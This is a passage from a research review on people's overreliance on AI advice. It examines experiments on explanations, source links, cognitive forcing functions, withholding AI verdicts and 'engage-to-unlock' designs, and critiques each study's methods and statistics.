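Checking the written route takes this participant as long as solving the maze, so the best choice is to accept the AI's suggestion, just as it would be with no explanation. With the drawn route, the best choice is to check. In a much easier maze, which takes 15 seconds to solve, the participant would gain 45 cents by solving it alone and would catch the AI's errors even without a route.

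In this example, checking is better than accepting when:

chance that the AI is wrong × (value of a right answer − cost of solving) > cost of checking

The left side is 0.2 × (50 − 20), or 6 cents, which is worth 18 seconds of effort. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the left side would be 1.5 cents, worth less than five seconds. The more reliable the AI is, the quicker a check has to be for people to have a reason to make it.

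Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right about 80% of the time. When its suggestion was wrong, the route it gave went through a wall. The researchers varied the size of the maze, the form of the route and the pay:

| Maze | Comparison | Effect on overreliance |
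|---|---|---|
| Easy (10 × 10) | Drawn route, against no route | No clear difference |
| Medium (25 × 25) | Drawn route, against no route | No clear difference |
| Hard (50 × 50) | Drawn route, against no route | Lower |
| Medium and hard | Drawn route, against written route | Lower |
| Hard | Route that turns blue after crossing a wall, against no route | Lower (0% of wrong suggestions accepted) |
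| Hard | 50 cents for each right answer, against 1 cent | Lower |

Written routes worked no better than no route. In the last study, participants could accept less pay to do a maze with an explanation. They gave up more pay for explanations of medium mazes than of easy ones, and more for drawn routes than for written ones.

Most of these results fit the account, though Vasconcelos and colleagues had also expected drawn routes to help in medium mazes. The 0% figure comes from only 15 people. In hard mazes, drawn routes also raised overall accuracy, so people were not just rejecting more suggestions, whether right or wrong.

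The effect of pay is the best evidence that people choose whether to check, because the mazes and explanations stayed the same while the reward changed. But money can't be the only benefit people weigh, because drawn routes also reduced overreliance in hard mazes in the first study, where participants earned nothing extra for right answers. Some presumably wanted to be right, and a few told the researchers they enjoyed the puzzles.

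Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally, in *In Search of Verifiability*, that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. They think it hardly matters whether the explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached that answer. They sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed verification. In all five where it did, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. In the other 24, people working with the AI either did not outperform both, or did so equally well when shown only the AI's answer and confidence score.

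The split is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the experiments themselves after the results were published. One of their five successes, a quiz-game experiment, is also doubtful because Bansal and colleagues, including Weld, had earlier listed it as one where the AI would have done better alone.

### Explanations and sources in chatbot answers

Chatbots usually explain their answers without being asked, and many now add links. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested both features on 308 people. Each participant answered eight hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from an AI that was wrong half the time. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. Participants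 could open the links but were asked not to search the web themselves.

| | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources without an explanation made people more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones, as a remedy for overreliance should.

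The best design depends on how often the AI is right. At the rates in the table, people would get the most questions right with only sources if the AI was right less than about 57% of the time. If the AI was right 90% of the time, they would get 74% of questions right with both features, 72% with only explanations, 69% with only sources and 63% with neither. These projections are rough because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, and people who saw neither feature agreed with the AI's wrong answers more often than with its right ones.

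Some of Theta's explanations contradicted its answers. For example, one answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes the share about half. People still agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions arose by chance and affected only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways.

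Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source link. When the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 37% of the time if they opened a source, 24% if they had sources but opened none, and about 20% if they had no sources. By these figures, more than 40% of the sources' benefit when the AI was wrong came from cases in which participants opened nothing, so checking may not explain the whole effect. The comparison is rough because participants chose whether to click.

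People open sources more readily when they don't have to leave the page. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people use an AI that judged whether eight claims were true, and half of its verdicts were wrong. Everyone could open two evidence documents inside the task. One group also saw a written explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. Participants either used the AI's verdict or chose to "do more research":

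| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts used | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Wrong verdicts used | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Participants who opened every document | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The explanations led people to open less evidence, although only three of the 208 participants opened no documents. The explanations did not significantly change how often people used wrong verdicts, but with about 70 participants in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

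Warren and colleagues conclude that evidence is central to how people judge an AI's output. Participants named it most often as a basis for their decisions, but every group had it, so the experiment can't show how much it reduced overreliance. The rates for wrong verdicts also aren't comparable with those for Theta's answers, because participants could choose more research without penalty, whereas Theta's users had to commit to an answer.

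*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared evidence and explanations more directly. Participants checked an AI's answers, which were details it had extracted from science news articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, and a third had a language model's explanation of the answer. Both the paragraphs and the explanations saved time. People with the paragraphs judged the answers about as accurately as people with the full article, but people with explanations missed more errors.

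The explanations may have done more harm here than in the fact-checking experiment because they replaced the evidence. Warren's participants could open the documents when an explanation seemed weak, and some reported spotting flaws in the AI's logic that way.

### Checkable and persuasive explanations

These results make sense if some explanations make an answer easier to check and others only make it more persuasive. An explanation can expose an error only if it looks different when the answer is wrong and the user can easily see the difference. A route that passes through a wall meets both conditions. So does a paragraph from the original article. In one of their planted errors, Irons and colleagues moved a Scottish study to Alberta, which a reader can catch by finding the place name in the original.

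The LSAT arguments failed this test because the researchers had written plausible arguments for wrong answers too. A paragraph of unfamiliar facts about Brazil also fails it, unless the facts contradict each other, because the user has nothing to compare them with. Fluent detail makes the answer sound better informed. So whether an explanation can be checked depends partly on the reader. A few lines of code may let a programmer confirm an answer quickly but only impress someone who can't read them.

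*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment in which seeing an AI's worked solutions didn't help students judge its answers. Nineteen students judged whether the AI's answers to competition-style math problems were right. They were correct 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the reasoning, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These students could already solve most of the problems, so seeing the reasoning could add little.

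Zhu and colleagues also used AI models in place of human judges to compare explanations from seven language models. Explanations from the more accurate models tended to be less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, mainly because those models' wrong answers were harder to catch. Rewording the explanations didn't help. For math, comparing several of the model's solutions and pointing out where they disagreed gave the judges new information and did help. If people respond as these AI judges did, users of better models will encounter fewer errors but find the remaining ones harder to spot.

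The clearest test of the cost-benefit account used mazes, where the explanation was always good enough to expose an error. None of these experiments tested what happens when the sources themselves are wrong. Theta's links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, and Warren and colleagues told participants to treat the evidence as reasonably reliable. Chatbots sometimes cite pages that don't support their claims or don't exist. Users who open such a link may catch the error, but those who only notice the link may trust the answer more. Several of Theta's users said that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible, and sources raised people's confidence even when the answer was wrong.

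The AI in these experiments was also wrong on 16% to 50% of questions. If this account is right, people will open fewer sources, even good ones, when a chatbot is wrong on only one question in 50. Testing this would take a long experiment with rare errors, in which researchers vary how quickly people can check an answer.

Sources are least useful for finding what an answer leaves out. Irons and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who worked from extracts were faster than those who searched the full text but missed more key information. With a page of the trial record for each witness, Aarons could have found in minutes that some of the witnesses did not exist, but not that a real one was missing.

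## Do cognitive forcing functions reduce overreliance?

Cognitive forcing functions, such as requiring people to answer before they see the AI's advice, are meant to help with the fact that many users never look at the evidence, even when they are given explanations and sources. In the best-known experiment, people followed fewer wrong suggestions but were no more accurate overall. Later tests have been less encouraging.

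### From diagnosis to AI advice

The idea comes from medicine. In 2003 the emergency physician Pat Croskerry described "cognitive forcing strategies" that doctors could use to avoid predictable errors in diagnosis. For example, because a doctor who finds one fracture on an X-ray may stop looking too soon, the doctor could make it a rule to look for a second. Such a rule works only if the doctor remembers it, unlike a forcing function in engineering, such as the mechanism that stops a microwave oven from starting with its door open.

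In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) distinguish two ways to reduce diagnostic errors. Educational strategies teach doctors about bias in advance, through courses or simulations. Cognitive forcing functions are used at the moment of decision and include checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and requests to rule out an alternative.

Teaching alone has had mixed results. Skitka's lesson on automation bias reduced one kind of error in the cockpit simulator. But in a controlled trial published by Sherbino and colleagues in 2014, medical students who had learned cognitive forcing strategies made about as many diagnostic errors as students who hadn't.

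Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that interventions at the moment of decision improve diagnosis more than teaching does, but that evidence is thin. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, cite a review in which most attempts to reduce bias worked at least partly. However, only 13 of the studies targeted health professionals, and their quality varied widely.

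O'Sullivan and Schofield's own trial shows that a step at the moment of decision can also fail. They analyzed the answers of 76 doctors and medical students to ten short cases, each written to trigger a particular bias. No AI was involved. After each case, half of the participants had to complete an on-screen checklist before continuing. It asked whether they were sure, what was lacking, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case would be. The checklist group got 2.8 cases right on average, compared with 3.1 for those without it.

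The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.94 fewer correct cases to 0.45 more. O'Sullivan and Schofield had hoped for one more correct case in ten, so even this small trial makes a benefit of that size unlikely.

People who used the SLOW checklist took only about 11 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether participants simply clicked through it. In separate interviews, doctors who used the checklist while thinking aloud said it made them more thoughtful and accurate. It may have worked better there, because people can't easily click through a checklist while explaining their reasoning to an interviewer.

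### Three ways to make people think first

Buçinca and colleagues tested forcing functions with AI advice on 199 people recruited online. Participants saw photographs of meals and, for each meal, had to remove the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavor. They made each choice from a list of about ten options, so someone guessing would have picked the right ingredient to remove about 10% of the time and got the whole substitution right about 1%.

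A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognized and suggested four replacements, with the carbohydrate reduction and flavor similarity of each. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognize the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different one. If it missed the rice on a plate, for example, a user could catch the error by looking at the photograph.

The experiment compared six conditions. In one, participants had no AI. In two others, they saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these also showed a confidence percentage whenever the AI was uncertain. The remaining three were forcing designs:

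- Participants made their own choice, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- Participants waited 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.
- Participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

Each participant answered 12 scored questions in each of two conditions. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs and report their results together:

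| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: followed its choice of ingredient to remove | (no advice) | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions: removed the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| All questions: whole substitution right | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing design followed it less often than people who used the AI without one, and they removed the right ingredient more than three times as often. Forcing undid a little under half of the harm from wrong advice, so they still did much worse than people without AI. Overall accuracy was about the same with and without forcing. The AI alone would have picked the right ingredient 75% of the time, well above either group.

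If forcing helped when the AI was wrong but not overall, it must have made people do worse when the AI was right. Going by the averages, people followed the AI's correct suggestions about which ingredient to remove about 72% of the time without forcing and 67% with it. Discrimination, the signal-detection measure of how well people told right suggestions from wrong ones, rose from about 0.2 to about 0.5 with forcing. Forcing therefore did more than make people warier of all advice, though they were still poor at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

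At the same rates, forcing would lower overall accuracy if the AI were right more than about 79% of the time. If the AI were right 90% of the time, people would remove the right ingredient on about 66% of questions without forcing and 63% with it. These estimates are rough because they come from rounded averages and because people might follow advice more readily if the AI were right more often.

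### Fast and slow thinking

Buçinca and colleagues explain overreliance with dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking that uses mental shortcuts (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). System 1 works well for most daily decisions, so people seldom make the effort to use System 2.

On this account, people form a general impression of how good the AI is and use it to decide whether to follow a suggestion, rather than judging each suggestion on its merits. They may then take an explanation as a sign of competence without reading it closely. A forcing function is meant to interrupt this habit.

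Each design has its own rationale. People who have already answered may be curious about why the AI disagrees, and people made to wait may form a hypothesis to compare with the AI's explanation. People may also consider advice more carefully if they asked for it, and may resist unsolicited advice that contradicts them.

The results fit this theory, but they don't show that people examined the explanations more carefully. All three designs gave people a chance to study the meal before they saw any advice. Someone who had already noticed the rice could reject a suggestion to replace the chicken without reading the explanation. To separate these possibilities, the experiment would have needed a group with a forcing function but no explanations.

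The cost-benefit account of checking explains the same result differently. Someone who has already worked out an answer needs almost no extra effort to compare it with the AI's. On this account, forcing would help because people had already done most of the work of checking, whichever kind of thinking they used.

### Who benefits, and who objects

A forcing function demands effort, so it might help most those high in need for cognition (the motivation to think hard). Buçinca and colleagues measured this trait with four questions and split participants into a high and a low half. The table shows what people did when the AI was wrong:

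| | High, no forcing | High, forcing | Low, no forcing | Low, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's choice of ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Removed the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Whole substitution right | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mostly helped the high half and could widen the gap between the two groups. The high half already did better, getting the whole substitution right on 44% of all questions, compared with 23% for the low half.

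The evidence for an unequal benefit is weaker than this conclusion suggests. On the choice of ingredient, both halves improved significantly, by 21 and 17 percentage points. On the whole substitution, only the high half improved significantly. But the researchers tested each half separately, and a significant gain in one and a nonsignificant gain in the other don't show that the gains differ.

People low in need for cognition were also less likely to follow wrong advice in the first place, but they were no better at spotting it. They more often picked some other wrong ingredient, which suggests that part of their lower overreliance came from making different mistakes.

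The paper is also widely known for finding that people dislike the designs that help them most. On average, participants were slightly less keen to use the forcing designs often (3.62 versus 3.78 on a five-point scale) and trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 versus 3.91), but neither difference was significant. They did rate the forcing designs as significantly more complex, though no more difficult.

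The main evidence that people dislike cognitive forcing functions is that, when the AI was wrong, they did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. Buçinca and colleagues see a trade-off between a design's effectiveness and its acceptability. But people who catch an AI making mistakes have good reason to trust it less and want it less, so this correlation could arise even if nobody minded the extra step.

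The evidence of dislike is stronger among people high in need for cognition, who liked and trusted the forcing designs significantly less than the simpler ones. The half with lower need for cognition rated both about equally. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people with less motivation to think might therefore accept stricter forcing designs and benefit more from them, but they did not test this.

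### Questions about an AI's plan

Some AI tools now show the user a plan before producing a long piece of work. A mistake in the plan can spoil all the work that follows, so the plan is a natural place for a forcing function. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people, who reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analyzing product reviews and reorganizing the minutes of a meeting. Three of the plans had a planted error (an incorrect step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), which carried over into the draft.

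Participants first judged whether the work was ready to use. One group then chose a step in the plan and identified what the AI had assumed. Another picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then judged the work again and wrote feedback on it. The researchers counted a case as overreliance if the feedback accepted faulty work.

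Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. The group asked that question had the lowest rate of overreliance, but the only significant difference was from the "what if" group, which had the highest. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The assumptions question may have reduced overreliance, the "what if" question may have increased it, or both.

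A second analysis, which adjusted for differences among people and tasks, seems to contradict the first. In it, the assumptions group had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002), which would mean that the question made people worse at reviewing. But this analysis also reverses the difference between tasks. People gave accurate feedback less often on faulty drafts in the raw data, but more often in the adjusted analysis.

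A possible explanation is that the second analysis scored accuracy backward. If it did, the odds ratio of 0.45 would be good evidence that the question helped, but if it didn't, the ratio is evidence of harm. This experiment is therefore weak evidence for recommending the question.

Uneven dropout may also have biased the results. Ghosh and colleagues assigned participants to the groups in rotation, but 60 people finished in the control group and only 45 in the assumptions group, so at least 14 people must have left the assumptions group. If the least patient people left, those who remained would look more careful than a typical user. But the question itself probably isn't what made them leave, since 59 people finished in the group that had to answer both questions.

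The questions did not significantly increase participants' overall workload. Participants rated the two questions together as significantly more helpful than either alone, although the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance. Ghosh and colleagues say that users found the "what if" question more helpful than the one about assumptions, but the difference in ratings was not significant. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried both, six preferred the question about assumptions and four preferred the "what if" question.

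The interviews suggest why asking about assumptions might help. One participant skimmed a draft and didn't know how to begin checking it. When asked about assumptions, the participant reread a step in the plan and noticed that the AI seemed to assume access to information missing from the source material. The question slowed this person down and also gave them something to look for. To answer the "what if" question, people have to imagine a different plan and follow its consequences, which is harder and may not lead them to the error. Another participant said the "what if" question "interrupted my thought process".

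### Errors that more thought may not reveal

A cognitive forcing function can help only if thinking about the case can reveal the error. This may explain the result of a study by Vejandla and colleagues, described in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026). The study tested three forcing interventions on decisions about psychiatric violence risk, with 373 participants. The interventions failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

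In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without AI, but when they received recommendations from a biased algorithm, both groups chose the police more often if the person was an African American or Muslim man.

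This kind of bias shows only when someone compares many cases, because a recommendation to call the police may look reasonable for any one caller. A user who stops to think about each case could still miss it. By contrast, a user can see from a photograph of a meal that the AI has overlooked the rice.

In the emergency experiment, people kept making unbiased decisions when the AI gave a descriptive flag instead of recommending an action. This supports the suggestion in Goddard's review that descriptions cause less automation bias than commands. But the experiment did not include a forcing function, so it can't show whether changing the form of the advice works better than adding one.

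### When a forced step becomes a click

Cognitive forcing functions can require people to do something, but they can't ensure that people think about the AI's advice. Someone who must answer before seeing the advice can enter any guess, and someone who must wait 30 seconds can look at a phone. If the advice appears only on request, a user who always wants it can get it with one extra click. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that requiring a written reply to a warning about manipulation had no detectable benefit over the warning alone.

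Courts already use a forced step of this kind when they require lawyers to sign a brief before filing it. The signature is supposed to mean that the lawyer vouches for the brief's contents, but Aarons signed his without checking it.

Experiments may underestimate this problem because researchers often exclude the people most likely to click through. Buçinca and colleagues removed 49 of their 260 recruits for repeatedly selecting ingredients that weren't on the plate. O'Sullivan and Schofield excluded about three-quarters of the people who started their trial. Most of them had quit after a question or two, and some had rushed through or typed nonsense. Excluding such data is reasonable when researchers want to know whether a step can work, but a company that adds the step to its product will still have careless users.

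It is also hard to tell whether people are thinking. Fischer and Schraffenberger note in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?* that there is no simple way to measure this, and they propose developing a questionnaire. But people may judge their own thinking poorly, since doctors praised the SLOW checklist even though it did not improve accuracy in the trial.

When people have to answer before seeing the AI's advice, their first answers are a more direct measure of whether they are still trying. They probably are if those answers are about as accurate as those of people working without AI. If accuracy falls over time, users are starting to treat the step as a formality.

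### The cost of forcing every decision

Users may also stop using a tool that slows them down. The psychologist Giuseppe Riva told Communications of the ACM, in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, that consumers typically abandon systems that demand mental effort, even if the effort would improve their decisions. Riva suggests that professionals in medicine or law may be more tolerant. Both claims are plausible, but the experiments on forcing functions provide little evidence about them, because participants were paid to finish and had no other tool to switch to.

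Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing functions only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision, chosen partly by the AI's uncertainty. In the earlier example, a chatbot's flag marked 160 of 1,000 answers and caught 70 of the 100 wrong ones. A 30-second wait before every answer would add up to more than eight hours, compared with 80 minutes if only the flagged answers had a wait. However, limiting the wait to flagged answers would do nothing about the 30 wrong answers the flag misses.

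A selective step would also burden users less when the AI is right, which matters more as AI improves. In the meal experiment, people appear to have missed some right answers because forcing applied to every question. However, if only some answers came after a wait, users would infer that those answers were doubtful. To find out whether the wait itself added anything, researchers would need to compare it with a plain warning on the same answers.

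Most of these tests lasted a single session. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes and the writing experiment about an hour, so neither can show how people respond to the same step every working day. They might learn to get past it with little thought, as they learn to ignore repeated warnings, or they might get into the habit of forming their own view first. Researchers could find out by following users for several weeks and tracking their first answers, how often they catch errors and whether they keep using the tool.

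### How much does simply paying attention achieve?

Even when a forcing function clearly works, the result can be hard to interpret. In a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman describes her disappointment at findings that people make better decisions when something interrupts them. If a pause is enough to prevent an error, people were probably not deliberating in the first place, and researchers who assumed they were may have misunderstood the problem.

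Hullman sees value in these findings, since the errors can be serious and a solution can be worthwhile even if it is easy. But she thinks they are more useful as a baseline than as results on their own. The effect of a forcing function indicates how much people can gain just by paying attention. Researchers can then test whether a more elaborate remedy, such as a new kind of explanation, does any better.

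Many experiments on explanations and warnings lack this baseline. If people catch more errors when an AI explains itself, they may have learned something from the explanation, or the extra text may just have made them pause. Likewise, Ghosh and colleagues' control group only clicked "Proceed", so even a clear advantage for the assumptions question would not have shown that assumptions were the right thing to ask about. A group that had to spend the same time rereading the plan would have been a fairer comparison.

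Hullman expects the harder problems to arise when people think carefully but start from mistaken beliefs. Cognitive forcing functions are least likely to help in those cases. For example, someone who believes that a chatbot looks up every fact could spend 30 seconds considering its answer and still see no reason to check it.

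## Does holding back part of the AI's output help?

Holding back part of an AI's output has reduced overreliance in some experiments, but the effect depends largely on which part is held back. The aim is to leave people some thinking to do or to keep them from seeing wrong answers, but this can also hide right answers or the information people would have used to catch a wrong one.

The waiting and click-to-see designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested also restrict output, but users get all of it once they wait or click. Other designs leave out part of the explanation, replace the AI's verdict with questions or evidence, unlock some of the AI's help only after the user has done some work, or give no answer to some questions.

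### Leaving out part of the explanation

Sander de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, tested whether an incomplete explanation makes people think. Users have to fill in the rest themselves and may then notice that the AI's suggestion is wrong. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 corrected a text. People relied less on wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, but they did better still with a full explanation.

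This result weakens the case for withholding. If people caught errors because the gap made them think, they should have caught fewer once it was filled. The simplest reading is that the explanation helped, and that leaving part of it out made it less helpful. That fits the cost-benefit account of Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people check an answer when checking takes little effort. Someone who sees only half of a route has to work out the other half before they can add up its length and compare it with an alternative.

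The result may not hold for explanations that are hard to check. For example, the arguments for wrong answers to law school questions mostly persuaded people, so shortening them might have done no harm. But where an explanation exposes errors, a designer who wants to withhold something should probably withhold the AI's answer rather than the explanation.

### Asking a question instead

An AI can withhold its verdict by turning its explanation into a question. Suppose someone reads, "My neighbor took vitamin C and her cold went away, so vitamin C cures colds." The AI could explain that one recovery doesn't show what caused it, or it could ask, "If one person recovers after taking a vitamin, does it follow that the vitamin was the cause?"

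In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) asked 204 people to judge whether statements on divisive social issues were logically valid. People who got questions from the AI were significantly better at recognizing flawed statements than people who got explanations or no feedback. According to MIT Media Lab's project page on this research, *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, the questions also made people want to consult more sources before making up their minds.

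The AI in this experiment was always correct, so nobody could overrely on it. The questions were also based on the AI's classification of each statement, and a reader could often guess the verdict from them. If the AI had wrongly classified a sound argument as flawed, it would have asked a leading question about a flaw that didn't exist. People might resist a misleading question more easily than a misleading explanation, since they have to supply the answer, but the experiment didn't test this. A gain on flawed statements could also come partly from greater suspicion of every statement, which would lower accuracy on valid ones.

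### Evidence for and against each option

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes a more thorough change called "evaluative AI". Miller illustrates it with two imaginary friends who both have excellent judgment. Bluster always tells you what to do and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against that option and any alternative you suggest, but never gives an answer. When Miller described the two in a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

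Most decision aids recommend an option and explain why. Miller argues that a recommendation makes people fixate on that option, and that an explanation does little for someone who disagrees, because it only defends the AI's choice. On this view, cognitive forcing functions don't solve the problem because they only delay the recommendation.

Miller's example is an aid for diagnosing skin lesions that covers seven possible diagnoses and highlights the three most likely without ranking them. A doctor who suspects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, selects it and sees that the lesion's location, color, scarring and occasional bleeding support the diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of color count against it. The doctor can examine the other diagnoses in the same way.

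The proposal draws on research into how experts decide. Miller cites Rudolph's study of trainee anesthesiologists, in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The trainees who did best quickly formed a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it. Evaluative AI is meant to support this approach.

Withholding the verdict doesn't remove the AI's influence. If the three diagnoses the aid highlights don't include the right one, the doctor may never consider it, which would be an omission error. Miller also acknowledges that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing several options takes more effort than accepting one. Miller therefore intends the proposal for important, infrequent decisions that leave time to think and for which a person is accountable.

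### Two tests with different results

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) soon tested the idea in *Towards the New XAI*. Participants judged whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price, using six features such as its age and location. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence without the prediction. A third saw the evidence for and against each price, also without a prediction.

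Le and colleagues calculated how strongly each feature supported each price:

weight of evidence = log (share of houses at this price with the feature / share of other houses with the feature)

If 60% of high-priced houses were new and only 20% of the others were, being new would have a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favor of a high price. If the shares were reversed, the weight would be −1.1. When all three prices are equally common, the AI predicts the price with the highest total weight.

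In two experiments, people given evidence on all three prices made more accurate decisions than people given a recommendation. They overrelied on the AI less but underrelied on it slightly more. They underrelied less than the group that saw only the evidence for the AI's hidden prediction. In their written comments, they drew more on the evidence and less on their own background knowledge than the other groups did.

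The group with evidence on every price never saw a recommendation, so overreliance in that group can only mean choosing the price that the AI had wrongly favored. An attentive participant could often have worked out that price by comparing the weights. The design therefore made the alternatives more visible and the AI's conclusion less prominent, but didn't fully hide it.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. Participants read 20 facts about each of four people and estimated the chance that each person earned more than the median income. They received £3 and a bonus of up to £6 for accurate estimates. Some worked alone, and others saw a recommendation, the evidence for and against, or both. In the group closest to Miller's proposal, people had to click a button to see the arguments for one side or the other. This group's estimates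 were not significantly better, and people engaged little with the evidence.

The buttons may explain much of the difference between the two results. Le and colleagues put the evidence on the screen, whereas Kornowicz's participants had to ask for it, an approach Miller recommends because it gives people control. People often don't open such material, and most participants in the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues didn't open the source links. Kornowicz's participants also made only four estimates each, a number chosen to make each decision feel important. With so few estimates, luck strongly affects a person's score, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

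The earlier findings that Kornowicz reviews are just as mixed. In one experiment by Lai and Tan, highlighting relevant words without a recommendation helped people slightly, and adding the recommendation helped them more. Gajos and Mamykina found that people made better decisions and learned more when they saw an explanation without a recommendation, but Le and colleagues point out that the AI in that experiment was always right.

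Overall accuracy may also hide some of the effects. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) tested five designs on 290 people, who judged whether a theme was present in a text. The designs included no AI, recommendations with or without extra information, and evidence with no recommendation. The study used signal detection to separate people's ability to spot a theme from their general readiness to say one was there. As the title indicates, performance was the same, but there was a bias that comparing accuracy alone would have missed.

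### Unlocking help after some work

A system can also withhold help until the user has started the task. This is like asking people to answer before they see advice, but the system also checks whether they have done something useful. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, tested a version called Engage-to-Unlock on 398 people, who wrote an essay about the four-day workweek using four short research summaries.

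The chatbot had two modes. In "Teach-me" mode, it asked questions and gave guidance. In "Tell-me" mode, it would also write text for the essay. The experiment compared four groups:

- People in the first group wrote without AI.
- People in the second group had a chatbot in Tell-me mode from the start.
- People in the Engage-to-Unlock group began in Teach-me mode and unlocked Tell-me once their draft contained a position and at least one argument for it. A language model checked the draft.
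- People in the time-matched group also began in Teach-me mode. Each was paired with someone from the Engage-to-Unlock group and got Tell-me after the same number of minutes, whatever they had written.

The time-matched group was there to show whether any benefit came from the work or only from the delay. Afterward, everyone judged eight AI-written passages about the same research without AI help. Half of the passages misreported the evidence or drew conclusions that it didn't support. The rates of noticing flaws in the table follow from the other published figures:

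| | Tell-me from the start | Engage-to-Unlock | Time-matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent writing | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Share of the essay copied from the AI | 47% | 27% | 25% |
| Minutes spent judging passages | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Flawed passages noticed | 49% | 49% | 53% |
| Type of flaw identified, when noticed | 78% | 90% | 84% |

People in the Engage-to-Unlock group judged the passages significantly faster than both other groups in the table. When they noticed a flaw, they were also significantly better at identifying its type than people who had Tell-me from the start. But they missed about half the flaws, as did everyone else. Overall accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences.

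Su and colleagues suggest that people who had to think about the research while writing needed less time to judge claims about it later. The extra time spent writing was about equal to the time saved on judging. Engage-to-Unlock users reported more effort, but not significantly more frustration or disruption.

It is less clear that the unlocking rule was responsible. People who had Tell-me from the start never had Teach-me mode, while people with Engage-to-Unlock sent 81% of their messages in that mode. Of the 98 who unlocked Tell-me, only 46 used it. The benefits may therefore have come from using a chatbot that guides instead of writing, whether or not Tell-me was locked at first. Testing this would have required a group with both modes available from the start.

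The time-matched group is also an imperfect comparison. Su and colleagues recruited it later instead of assigning people to it at random, and 34 of its 94 members submitted their essays without ever getting Tell-me, 14 of them because of a software fault. Of the 60 who got it, 16 still had an empty page at the time, so the delay alone didn't make everyone start writing. Yet the group wrote for about as long as the Engage-to-Unlock group, copied about as much from the AI and judged the passages about as accurately.

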